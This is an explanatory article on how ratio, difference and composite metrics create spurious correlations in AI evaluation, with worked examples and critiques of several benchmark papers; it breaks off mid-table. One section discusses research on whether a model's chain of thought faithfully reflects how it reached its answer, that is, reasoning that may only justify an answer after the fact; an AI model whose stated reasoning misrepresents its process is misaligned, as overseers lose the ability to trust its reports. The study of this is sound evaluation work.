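# Spurious patterns created by ratio and composite metrics in AI evaluation

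## Component scores, composite scores and what counts as a spurious pattern

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, grades its responses and reports the grades as numbers. A component is a quantity the evaluation measures directly, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly or the share of dangerous requests it refused. Evaluators often combine components into a single score, called a composite metric, by dividing, subtracting, multiplying or taking a weighted average. People use composites in leaderboards, developers' safety documents and research papers to rank models, track progress and argue that one property of a model is correlated with another.

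Combining scores can create patterns that come from the arithmetic. Two scores with the same divisor tend to correlate even when nothing else connects them, as the statistician Karl Pearson pointed out in 1897. A total can also stay level while its parts move in opposite directions. A reader who mistakes these patterns for facts about AI systems will draw the wrong conclusion, even though the numbers are correct.

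### From responses to rates

Every component score starts with a grading rule. The simplest rule marks each answer right or wrong, and accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. Many evaluations add a third grade, the abstention, for when the model declines to answer or admits that it does not know. The abstention rate is the share of questions with that grade. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for factual recall on 41 topics. The model has no web access, and graders mark each answer correct, incorrect or an abstention.

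Safety evaluations use the same kind of count on different prompts. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. For plain harmful requests, Anthropic reports the harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the model's response did not facilitate the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts the model declined, was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. These two rates have different denominators, harmful prompts and benign prompts, so neither can be calculated from the other.

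Even a plain count depends on decisions about what to count. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the earlier Claude Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place on roughly 8% of the tasks. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers in its scores. Vals AI, another tester, published two sets of results, one with the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

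Four more rates come from a single table of counts. Suppose a safety filter reads 1,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful, and flags those it takes to be harmful:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags (180/200, or 90%). The true negative rate is the share of benign requests that the filter lets through (760/800, or 95%). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful (180/220, or 82%). Accuracy is the share of all requests that the filter classifies correctly (940/1,000, or 94%).

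A filter that never flagged anything would have 80% accuracy on these requests, with a true negative rate of 100% and a true positive rate of zero. Precision has a different weakness: it depends on the proportion of requests that are harmful. If only 20 of the 1,000 requests were harmful and the filter kept its true positive rate of 90% and true negative rate of 95%, it would flag 18 harmful requests and 49 benign ones. Its precision would drop to 27% even though the filter had not changed.

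### Correlation and relative spread

Most claims about composites concern several models at once. For example, four hypothetical models might score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on benchmark A and 5, 10, 15 and 50, respectively, on benchmark B.

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect rising line). It equals the covariance (the average product of the two scores' distances from their own means) divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Here, r = 175 / (11.18 × 17.68) = 0.89. It is below 1 because the fourth model's jump to 50 means the points don't all lie on a straight line.

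Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation done on ranks instead of scores. The four models are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 on both benchmarks, so the correlation is 1.00 no matter how far ahead the last model is.

R-squared is the share of the variance in one quantity that a fitted model accounts for. For a straight line with one predictor, it equals r². Here r² is 0.78, so a line that predicts B scores from A scores accounts for 78% of the variance in the B scores. This can be true even if A has no influence on B.

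The coefficient of variation measures spread relative to size by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. For A it is 11.18/55 = 0.20 and for B it is 17.68/20 = 0.88. It matters for ratios because a component that varies little relative to its mean barely affects a quotient. Unlike r, it also depends on where zero lies. Three models with accuracies of 90%, 92% and 94% have a coefficient of variation of 0.018, but their error rates of 10%, 8% and 6% have a coefficient of variation of 0.20. An evaluator could therefore describe the same three models as nearly identical or widely spread, depending on whether accuracy or error rate is used.

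### How evaluators combine components

Call the share of legitimate requests that a model completes A, and the share of harmful requests that it refuses B. Three invented models show what each way of combining does:

| Composite | Model X (A = 0.9, B = 0.3) | Model Y (A = 0.3, B = 0.9) | Model Z (A = 0.6, B = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, A/B | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Difference, A − B | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
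| Product, A × B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Average with equal weights, (A + B)/2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Evaluators have sensible reasons for each. Ratios serve fair comparison: a large model may solve more tasks than a small one and also cost more to run, so tasks solved per dollar puts the two on one footing. (A/B in the table would be an odd choice, since a model could raise it by refusing fewer harmful requests.)

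A score computed as a difference lets bad outcomes cancel good ones. The net score on AA-Omniscience is the correct share minus the incorrect share, with abstentions worth nothing, so a model gains from guessing only when it is right more often than wrong. But the subtraction loses information. A model with 62% correct and 5% incorrect gets 0.57, the same as a model with 72% correct and 15% incorrect. Something similar happened with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57, slightly below that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the error bars. The newer model abstained less and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, a change that the net score alone does not show.

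Products penalise imbalance. Model Z has a higher product than X and Y although all three have the same average, and a model that refused every request (A = 0, B = 1) would have a product of 0 but an average of 0.5. Weighted averages give one number for a decision, such as which model to buy or whether this year's models are better than last year's. The Intelligence Index, which combines 10 tests, is a composite made for such decisions.

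Some real models are lopsided too, like the invented model X. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a model that had the highest rate of helping with benign and dual-use security tasks among the models compared, and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. On factual recall, DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on both the AA-Omniscience Index and its accuracy component. It came 15th on the non-hallucination rate, which concerns how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. The index is a reasonable summary for someone who wants a well-informed model, but someone who cannot check the answers needs the non-hallucination rate.

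### Same total, opposite profiles

Models X and Y have the same sum, 1.2, but X is helpful and lax, while Y is strict and unhelpful. A leaderboard that ranked them on the average would correctly show a tie, but readers would be wrong to conclude from it that the two models behave alike.

An evaluator can make a subtler error with the same numbers. Suppose they want to compare models "of equal overall quality", so they keep only those with a sum of 1.2, and then find that helpfulness and refusal trade off perfectly. The correlation between A and B across X, Y and Z is exactly −1 because B = 1.2 − A for every model they kept. This selection would have produced the same trade-off even if A and B were unrelated in the full set of models.

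*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 32,954 English questions labelled by subject, and compared pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within five percentage points of each other. The median gap within a pair was 1.24 points overall, but 4.70 points when the absolute gaps in each subject were averaged. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in an overall score but not in an average of absolute gaps. With the same subject weights, the by-subject figure can therefore never be lower than the overall one. The paper also found that 29.5% of model pairs swapped places between Science and Art & Sports, which is more telling, even if some of those swaps involve near-ties. The paper still describes aggregate scores as vital for following progress at a high level. That seems right,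 since averaging loses little when the question is whether models in general have improved.

### What makes a pattern spurious

A spurious pattern is a correlation, trend, ranking or stability in a composite that comes from the composite's formula rather than from a relation between the things measured. One example is the perfect trade-off among models whose scores sum to 1.2.

The nearest established idea is the "tautological association", which Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2024) describe for epidemiology in *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs*. It arises when an analyst relates a derived variable to one of its components, or to another derived variable that shares a component. Their example is national income per head and carbon dioxide emissions per head, which are both divided by population. They also show that holding a whole constant makes its parts depend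 on one another. Selecting models by the sum of their component scores has this effect.

Berrie and colleagues argue that tautological associations are neither erroneous nor biased as statistics. The correlation between two per-head figures exists and accurately reflects their common divisor. The mistake is attributing it to another cause. "Spurious" therefore describes an interpretation as much as a number, and a composite can contain both a real relation and an arithmetical one. Separating them requires working out what the formula would produce if the components were unrelated, and examining the components themselves. Component-wise baselining, for example, compares each component with its own chance or control result before anyone interprets the composite.

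Three other problems often go by the same name. One is confounding, in which a third factor influences both quantities. Models trained with more computing power tend to be better at both mathematics and programming, so the two scores rise together even if neither skill helps the other. This correlation is visible in the component scores before anyone combines them, whereas the arithmetical kind appears only when someone forms a composite or selects on it. One quantity can cause both problems. In the income and emissions example, population is a confounder because it influences both total income and total emissions, and it also becomes a shared term when both totals are divided by it. An analyst who divides by model size to "control for" size runs the same risk.

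Unrelated scores can correlate strongly by chance when there are few models. If both scores are normally distributed, r is above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 39% of the time with five models and about 0.02% of the time with fifty. Adding models makes such chance correlations rarer, but it doesn't remove a correlation created by the metric's formula and only estimates it more precisely.

Machine learning researchers mostly use "spurious correlation" in another sense, to mean a misleading cue that a model picks up from its training data. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, call such cues shortcuts, meaning correlations in the training data that may not hold on new cases. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, contrast this usage with the statistical one, in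 which a spurious correlation is any non-causal relationship due to coincidence or confounding. They found that very few of the machine learning papers they reviewed relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on unseen data, resembled what a human would use, or did harm.

Bell and Wang discuss an image model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospitals. The model had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient, whose position differed slightly between hospitals, and used it to predict disease. This fault is in what the model learned, and it can inflate a component score such as accuracy even when no composite is calculated. To expose it, an evaluator needs new X-rays from a hospital where the token no longer predicts the disease. To expose a spurious pattern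 in a composite, an evaluator needs only the component scores and the formula that combined them.

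## Correlations created by a shared term

In an 1897 paper, Karl Pearson used a story to illustrate the danger of dividing one bone's length by another's, which biologists often did to put large and small animals on one scale. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, a paper on the speed of evolution, retells the story. A biologist divides the lengths of the femur (thigh bone) and tibia (shin bone) in each specimen by the length of the humerus (upper arm bone), expecting the two ratios to correlate strongly if the bones in each group belong together. An imp has secretly shuffled the bones between specimens, but the ratios still correlate because they share a denominator.

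The correlation comes from the humerus. A group that happened to get a short humerus tends to have two large ratios, whichever femur and tibia it got, and a long humerus tends to make both ratios small. The humerus is a shared term, meaning a component of both quantities being compared. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* quotes Pearson's advice that "a statement of the amount of spurious correlation ought always to be made". Pearson also worked out how to calculate that amount.

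### How much correlation a shared divisor creates

Take three unrelated components x, y and z, and write each as its mean times one plus a relative deviation: x = mx(1 + a), y = my(1 + b) and z = mz(1 + c). The standard deviation of a is then Vx, the coefficient of variation of x, and the same goes for b and Vy, and for c and Vz. If c is small, dividing by 1 + c is almost the same as multiplying by 1 − c. Ignoring products of two small deviations,

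x/z ≈ (mx/mz)(1 + a − c)

y/z ≈ (my/mz)(1 + b − c)

In relative terms, the first ratio deviates from its mean by a − c and the second by b − c. Since a, b and c are unrelated, the covariance of these deviations comes entirely from c and equals Vz². Their variances are Vx² + Vz² and Vy² + Vz². Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives Pearson's approximation:

r ≈ Vz² / √((Vx² + Vz²)(Vy² + Vz²))

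If all three components have the same coefficient of variation V, the correlation is V²/(2V²), or 0.5. If the divisor varies twice as much as the other two, it is 4V²/(5V²), or 0.8. If the divisor varies half as much, it is 0.2. A constant divisor creates no correlation, so dividing every model's score by the same number of questions is harmless.

George Udny Yule, a statistician who had worked under Pearson, included this result in his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, first published in 1911. One exercise uses Pearson's skull measurements, with coefficients of variation of 3.89% for breadth, 3.50% for height and 3.24% for length. If the measurements were combined at random, the breadth/length and height/length ratios would still have a correlation of about 0.43.

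The approximation needs deviations that are small compared with the mean. Skull measurements meet that condition, but the costs of AI models often don't, since one model may cost many times as much to run as another. Taking logarithms avoids this problem. Because log(x/z) equals log x − log z, the formula holds exactly for the logarithms of the ratios, with the standard deviations of log x, log y and log z in place of the coefficients of variation. Suppose two benchmark scores each have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, and cost has one of 1.0. Even if coding, translation and cost were all unrelated, "coding tasks solved per dollar" and "translations accepted per dollar" would correlate at 0.96 on the log scale, and a chart of one against the other would mostly show which models are cheap.

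In practice the components are rarely unrelated. Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995), in *Statistical considerations regarding the use of ratios to adjust data*, give Pearson's fuller version, which includes the correlations between the components:

r ≈ (rxy·Vx·Vy − rxz·Vx·Vz − ryz·Vy·Vz + Vz²) / √((Vx² + Vz² − 2·rxz·Vx·Vz)(Vy² + Vz² − 2·ryz·Vy·Vz))

In their invented survey of diets, fat intake and sugar intake have a correlation of 0.15 with each other, and correlations of 0.30 and 0.50, respectively, with total calories. The 0.15 is exactly what the link with total calories would produce (0.30 × 0.50), so the partial correlation, the correlation left after holding total calories fixed, is zero. But an investigator who tries to control for total calories by using percentages finds a strong correlation between the percentage of calories from fat and the percentage from sugar. Allison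 and colleagues put it at 0.86, although entering their means, standard deviations and correlations in the formula gives about 0.7. Even at the lower figure, dividing by total calories has created a strong correlation between two variables whose partial correlation is zero.

### A ratio against its own denominator, and products with a common factor

The same method works for other combinations. For x/z against z, the relative deviations are a − c and c. Their covariance is −Vz², so

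r ≈ −Vz / √(Vx² + Vz²)

When the numerator and denominator are uncorrelated and have equal coefficients of variation, the formula gives a correlation of −0.71 between the ratio and its denominator. Allison and colleagues constructed ten pairs of numbers in which numerator and denominator were uncorrelated, and found a correlation of −0.675 between the ratio and its denominator. The formula gives −0.63 for their data, which is close given that both coefficients of variation are above 0.3.

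This correlation disappears only when x is proportional to z on average, meaning that the regression line of x on z passes through the origin. If x and z are related, the covariance becomes rxz·Vx·Vz − Vz², which is zero under that condition. Allison and colleagues make this "zero intercept" their condition for using a ratio to control for its denominator, and they warn that small departures from it can matter a great deal.

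A fixed overhead can make a ratio correlate with its denominator. Suppose a coding agent uses 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) to read its instructions, and then 10 tokens for every line of code it writes. It uses 20 tokens per line on a 100-line program and 11 tokens per line on a 1,000-line program. Someone who plotted tokens per line against program length might conclude that the agent works more efficiently on long programs, although it uses the same 10 tokens to write each line.

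Rates of change have a similar problem. The evolution paper points out that because a rate is change divided by time, plotting it against time amounts to plotting 1/time against time. If the amount of change were the same over every interval, the points would fall on a line with a slope of exactly −1 on logarithmic axes. The paper hypothesizes that this reciprocal relation, together with measurement error, explains why evolution appears to run faster over short periods. A chart of benchmark points gained per month against months between two model releases has the same structure, so a steep fall in it would not by itself be evidence that progress comes in bursts.

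For two products with a common factor, xz and yz, the relative deviations are a + c and b + c. Their covariance is again Vz², so Pearson's approximation applies unchanged. Suppose an evaluator multiplies a model's coding score and its translation score by the same reliability score, the share of sessions that finish without a crash. If reliability has a coefficient of variation of 0.2 and the other two scores have 0.1, the products correlate at about 0.8 even when the three components are unrelated. When the common factor multiplies one quantity and divides the other, the correlation is negative, about −0.8 in this example.

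### Gains against baselines

Subtraction can also create a correlation through a shared term. Researchers often test several models, change something (a prompt, a tool or a round of training), test them again, and ask which improved most. If the first score is B, for baseline, and the second is T, the gain is G = T − B. When researchers compare the gain with the baseline, B is in both quantities.

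Four invented models show the effect:

| Model | Baseline B | Later score T | Gain T − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The baseline does not predict the later score. Of the two models with low baselines, one later scored 40 and the other 60, and the same was true of the two with high baselines. Yet the low-baseline models gained 10 points on average and the high-baseline models lost 10, and the correlation between gain and baseline is −0.71.

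The algebra is short and needs no approximation. The covariance of T − B with B is cov(T, B) − var(B). If T and B are independent, the first term is zero. If both have variance s², the covariance is −s² and the variance of the gain is 2s², so

r = −s² / (s × √2·s) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

Independence is an extreme assumption for AI models, because a model that does well on a test will usually do well on it again. If T and B have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between gain and baseline is −√((1 − ρ)/2), which is −0.5 when ρ is 0.5 and still −0.22 when ρ is 0.9.

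Measurement noise alone can make gains correlate negatively with baseline scores. Suppose a new prompt improves every model by exactly 10 points. The test has 100 questions, so the score of a model that is right about half the time has a random error of about 5 points. The models' true abilities also have a standard deviation of 5 points. If each test uses fresh questions, the scores before and after the change correlate at about 0.5. The gain then correlates with the baseline at about −0.5, even though every model's true gain was the same, because models that were unlucky on the first test seem to benefit most from the prompt. Almost any noisy before-and-after comparison will therefore appear to show that the weakest models improved most.

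*Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* describes such pairs as mathematically coupled. It notes that most writers on the subject agree that correlations between coupled variables are at least problematic, but that their explanations differ and are often ambiguous. Part of the difficulty is choosing what to compare the correlation with, because zero is the wrong standard when the formula alone would give −0.5 or −0.71.

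### A test on six collections of agent runs

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) reports a relationship between gain and baseline, then checks whether the arithmetic alone could produce it. The paper asks whether one can predict which runs will fail when AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, are at work. One predictor is run size (the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents), which can be read directly from the log. The other takes more work to obtain and consists of four features describing which earlier steps each step relied on. Zhao measured how much these dependency features improved prediction when added to run size.

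The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. These are the results on six corpora, or collections of recorded runs:

| Corpus | Run size alone | Run size plus dependency | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.619 | 0.665 | +0.046 |
| SWE-agent | 0.628 | 0.713 | +0.085 |
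| SWE-Gym | 0.663 | 0.804 | +0.142 |
| OpenHands | 0.698 | 0.695 | −0.004 |
| tau2-bench | 0.722 | 0.706 | −0.015 |
| web | 0.765 | 0.756 | −0.009 |

(Small mismatches come from rounding.) The dependency features help only in the three corpora where run size predicts worst. This pattern and the correlation of −0.658 between gain and baseline seem to suggest that knowing what a step relied on matters most when run size is a poor predictor. Spearman's rank correlation is −0.714. Kendall's, which compares the order of every pair of corpora, is −0.467, because in four of the 15 pairs the corpus with the higher baseline also has the larger gain.

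Each corpus's gain is its combined score minus its baseline, and the same baseline determines the corpus's place in the order. Zhao therefore ran a permutation test to see what correlations this arithmetic produces without the claimed relation. The test kept each corpus's baseline and reassigned the six combined scores among the corpora in all 720 possible ways. The observed correlation fell well inside the range of results, with a two-sided p-value of 0.56 for Pearson's correlation and 0.79 for Kendall's. Zhao concludes that the ordering is compatible with the arithmetic alone. The test does not rule out the dependency effect, because this design, with six points, cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

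Across the six corpora, the combined score and the baseline have a weak positive correlation of about 0.31. The gain, which is the combined score minus the baseline, has a correlation of −0.66 with the baseline. This is fairly strong compared with zero, but it is weaker than the roughly −0.75 expected if the two scores were independent with the same spreads.

Zhao raises the same objection to a more striking result. When the predictor was trained on five corpora and tested on the sixth, the gains ranked in exactly the reverse order of the baselines, a Kendall correlation of −1.000. But the baselines covered a range 2.85 times as wide as the combined scores did. If the ranges are used in place of standard deviations, independent baselines and combined scores would give a Pearson correlation of about −0.94 between baseline and gain, because subtracting a widely varying number from a nearly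 constant one mostly reverses its order. Zhao reports no calibrated test of this result and does not infer a mechanism from it.

The problem lies in comparing gains across corpora. The gain on any single corpus compares two predictors on the same runs, and it may or may not be real regardless of the ordering across corpora. Other checks are more informative about that gain. On SWE-Gym, the corpus with the largest gain, Zhao added the logarithm and the reciprocal of run length to the baseline, and the gain fell from +0.142 to −0.006. Apparently, the dependency features had helped there mostly by describing run size better.

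### Ratios in regression

Regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with several predictors at once, does not protect against spurious correlations if ratios go into it as variables. Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, found that even a single ratio, used as the outcome or as one of the predictors, can lead to incorrect or misleading inferences. He recommended that researchers avoid ratios in regression analyses. By his account, biologists and statisticians had largely ignored the warnings of Pearson and others for most of a century.

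Suppose an agent's bill for a session is $50 plus $2 per task, regardless of how many mistakes it makes. An evaluator regresses cost per task on mistakes per task. In a session with 10 tasks and 5 mistakes, cost per task is $7.00 and there are 0.5 mistakes per task. In a session with 100 tasks and 5 mistakes, the figures are $2.50 and 0.05. Mistakes therefore seem to raise the cost. This happens because dividing the bill by the number of tasks turns the fixed $50 into 50/tasks, and mistakes per task also contains 1/tasks. The regression has no separate term for 1/tasks, so the coefficient on mistakes per task picks up the fixed cost.

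Regressing the total bill on the number of mistakes and the number of tasks, with an intercept, would have given the right answer, because the intercept accounts for the $50. Allison and colleagues recommend considering such regressions instead of ratios. Separate terms can also fit curved relations, which a simple ratio cannot. They describe a stricter test for claims that the ratio matters beyond what its two parts contribute. The regression includes the numerator, the reciprocal of the denominator and their product, and the test is whether the product still has an effect.

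Allison and colleagues are less severe than Kronmal. They object to indiscriminate use of ratios but accept that a ratio can work well when the underlying relation is multiplicative. They also exempt quantities such as odds ratios, which no one computes to control for a denominator. Their position seems better for AI evaluation. A buyer who wants to know the cost per solved task needs that ratio, and reporting it is fine. Kronmal's warning applies when someone then uses the ratio to explain another quantity.

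Allison and colleagues strongly discourage forming ratios from scores that have no fixed zero, such as those from many psychological scales. Ratings from head-to-head contests between models are of this type, because only the differences between them have meaning. Suppose model P has a rating of 1,200 and costs $1, while model Q has a rating of 1,500 and costs $2. P has the higher rating per dollar, 1,200 to 750. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating does not change which model would win a contest, but it puts Q ahead on rating per dollar, 250 to 200.

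### Yule's reply

Pearson treated the original measurements as the real quantities and the ratios as artificial. Yule pointed out that the reverse is equally possible. If the ratios x/z and y/z are unrelated, multiplying each by z gives x and y, which correlate because they share a factor. In that case, the spurious correlation is between the absolute measurements. Yule argued that to know whether the ratios or the absolute measurements are misleading, one has to know which of them the causes under investigation act on directly.

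This matters for language models because their answers vary so much in length. Suppose models differ in how often they get a date wrong per sentence and how often they get a name wrong, and the two rates are unrelated across models. An evaluator who counts errors per answer will find that models with many wrong dates also have many wrong names, because models that write more have more chances to make both mistakes. If the error rates have a coefficient of variation of 0.3 and answer length has one of 0.6, the counts correlate at about 0.8. Dividing the counts by length removes this correlation. But if the errors can happen only once per answer, such as misreading the question at the start, they don't depend on length, and dividing by it would create a correlation.

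Yule's argument rules out a blanket preference for raw counts, though ratios can still mislead. It also means the evaluator has to say what process produced the numbers, which is often unknown for AI systems.

Brown, Greenwood and Wood made an early attempt to settle the matter with data from medical statistics. In *A Study of Index Correlations* (1914), they examined whether deaths from two diseases were associated across districts after allowing for population. With population held fixed, one can correlate either the numbers of deaths or the death rates. Pearson had argued that the two results must agree, but his algebra assumed small deviations, and Brown and colleagues found large differences between them in many real datasets. The correlation based on raw numbers was far more sensitive to a few very large districts, and in extreme cases a single observation could determine its sign.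 For short series, they leaned towards using the rates.

They also found that holding population fixed rarely made a significant difference to the correlation between two death rates. This fits the zero-intercept condition. Deaths are roughly proportional to population, so the death rates in their data had little correlation with population, and the shared divisor had little effect. AI evaluators could make the same check by correlating each ratio with its denominator before correlating two ratios. If tokens per task barely varies with the number of tasks, dividing by the number of tasks is probably harmless.

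### Does a counterexample rule out an artifact?

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few evaluation papers that discuss shared terms, and it argues that its correlations are not mathematical artifacts. The benchmark gives models long-answer questions in medicine, finance and law, each asked either alone or at the end of a conversation. A grading model compares each answer with a list of reference facts and notes which facts the answer states correctly and which it contradicts.

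Two of the metrics measure efficiency. Both divide the number of tokens in the answer, one by the number of facts it gets right and the other by the number it contradicts. Across 13 models, the two metrics have an R-squared of 0.79 (a correlation of 0.89). Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that most models are uniformly concise or uniformly verbose, "rather than selectively efficient" in how they convey correct and incorrect information.

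They acknowledge that the metrics share a numerator, and answer with a counterexample in which a 100-token answer is checked against 10 reference facts. If the answer gets 5 facts right, it uses 20 tokens per correct fact. It could contradict between 0 and 5 of the others, so tokens per contradicted fact can vary while tokens per correct fact stays at 20. They give a similar example in which the second metric stays fixed and the first varies. Because neither metric determines the other, they conclude that the correlation is an empirical finding about models.

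The counterexample is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion because it rules out only a deterministic link, in which one metric would fix the value of the other. Pearson's bone ratios have no such link either. The biologist could hold femur/humerus constant and get any value of tibia/humerus by swapping in a different tibia, yet the two ratios would still correlate at about 0.5. To rule out an artifact, Chen and colleagues would have to show that the observed correlation is larger than the shared numerator alone would produce.

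Their published results allow a rough estimate of how much of this correlation the shared numerator creates. Pearson's approximation works for shared numerators as well as shared divisors. Multiplying a model's tokens per correct fact by the share of reference facts it got right gives an approximate index of its answer length. Across the 13 models in both settings, this index has a coefficient of variation of about 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the share of facts that models got right and 0.21 for the share they contradicted. If length and the two shares were unrelated, the formula would give a correlation of about 0.83, or an R-squared of 0.69. The estimate is crude, partly because the metrics average ratios over many questions, but it suggests that most of the 0.79 would remain even if models' correct facts, errors and answer lengths were unrelated.

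The shared numerator also limits how well the metrics can measure selective efficiency, because both count all the tokens in the answer. A model that stated its correct facts briefly and rambled through its mistakes would get the same scores as one that did the opposite, as long as the totals matched. The correlation does reflect that models differ much more in how long their answers are than in how many facts they get right or wrong, which is useful to know, but answer length alone would have shown it.

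When an answer contradicts no facts, the metric would divide by zero, so Chen and colleagues fill in the highest value found in the dataset. This can create a link between metrics if the maximum comes from each model's own answers, as their formula implies, although they argue that inserting a constant cannot. A model that writes long answers will then tend to have a high maximum, which goes into its average every time it avoids a contradiction, so answer length affects the metric twice.

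Chen and colleagues make the same kind of argument about another pair of metrics, and their conclusion holds up better there. One score combines how many of the reference facts a model covers with how many of its own statements are correct. The other does the same for contradictions. Models that do well on the first tend to have fewer contradictions, with an R-squared of 0.58. A fact cannot be both supported and contradicted, which could create a negative correlation, but models were typically well below that limit. They got a little over 40% of the facts right and contradicted about 10%, so around half were neither supported nor contradicted. Both scores also divide by the number of statements a model makes, which pushes the correlation upwards. The observed correlation is still negative, so the formulas are an unlikely explanation for it. However, differences in general ability between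 models could easily produce it through ordinary confounding.

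## Dividing by a baseline or by a performance gap

Evaluators often divide a raw score by a reference value to make it fairer. The reference may be the score that a biased or guessing model would get, or the gap between a weak model and a strong one. In both cases, the normalised score varies with the reference as well as the raw score. If ten models have the same raw score but their reference values fall as accuracy rises, their normalised scores will rise with accuracy. A single ratio can create this pattern if its divisor is related to the quantity on the other axis, whereas Pearson's bone-length example involved two ratios with a shared divisor.

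### A faithfulness score that followed accuracy

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues proposed testing this by asking each question twice, once with reasoning and once without, and counting how often the answer stayed the same. They treated a high share of unchanged answers as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the reasoning may only justify an answer the model would have given anyway. Across a family of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the share was lowest at 13 billion, which suggested that mid-sized models reason most faithfully.

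Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, checked whether the pattern held for other models. They tested 15 open models from three families: Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the larger FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion) and Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion). The models answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks, in subjects such as school science, logic and mathematics. The Pythia models showed a similar V shape, lowest at 1 billion parameters. For Llama 2, the share of unchanged answers rose with size.

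The left side of the V looked suspicious because the smallest models could barely do the tasks. Some models prefer a particular letter whatever the question. In a talk on the paper, Bentham and colleagues gave the example of a model that answers D both before and after the options are reordered, even though D is now a different number. Such a model never changes its answer, so it gets the worst possible faithfulness score. Letter preference can distort accuracy too. In their version of the TruthfulQA benchmark, the correct answer was always A, and the smallest Pythia model scored 100% without reasoning, but 26% after they shuffled the options.

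To correct for this, they divided the raw score by a measure of letter preference:

normalised unfaithfulness = (share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning) / (share of questions with the same letter before and after shuffling the options)

Neither run in the denominator used reasoning. The left side of the V mostly flattened out, but a new pattern appeared. The R-squared between accuracy and the score was 0.025 before normalisation, meaning the two were almost unrelated, and 0.740 after it.

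### Where the correlation comes from

One explanation is that the denominator falls as models get better at the task. Suppose each question has four options. A model that recognises the right answer will choose it again after the shuffle. By chance, that answer keeps its old letter a quarter of the time, so the denominator is 0.25. A model that mostly picks the same letter whatever the options say might repeat it 90% of the time, which makes the denominator 0.9. If each model gives the same answer with and without reasoning on 80% of questions, the difference in denominators alone makes their normalised scores 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89.

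Three simple policies show what the normalised score rewards:

| Policy | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Knows every answer | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

With the correction, a model that always picks A no longer gets the same score as one that knows every answer. But the normalised score mostly separates models that can do the task from those that can't. A model that knows every answer gets the maximum "unfaithfulness" score even if it describes its reasoning perfectly.

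This explanation is an inference, because the paper's tables don't list the denominators. A chart in the appendix supports it by showing that, after a shuffle, larger models repeat the same letter less often and the same answer more often.

Division can't be the whole cause, however. Bentham and colleagues also tried a correction that doesn't divide by anything. They put the options in a different order in the runs with and without reasoning, and counted how often the model chose the same answer, wherever it appeared. The R-squared with accuracy was even higher, at 0.862. Their results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, show why:

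| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer, options in the same order | Same answer, options reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 24.8% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Pythia DPO 410M | 25.4% | 84.0% | 24.6% |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 25.4% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.1% | 65.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.1% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.7% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

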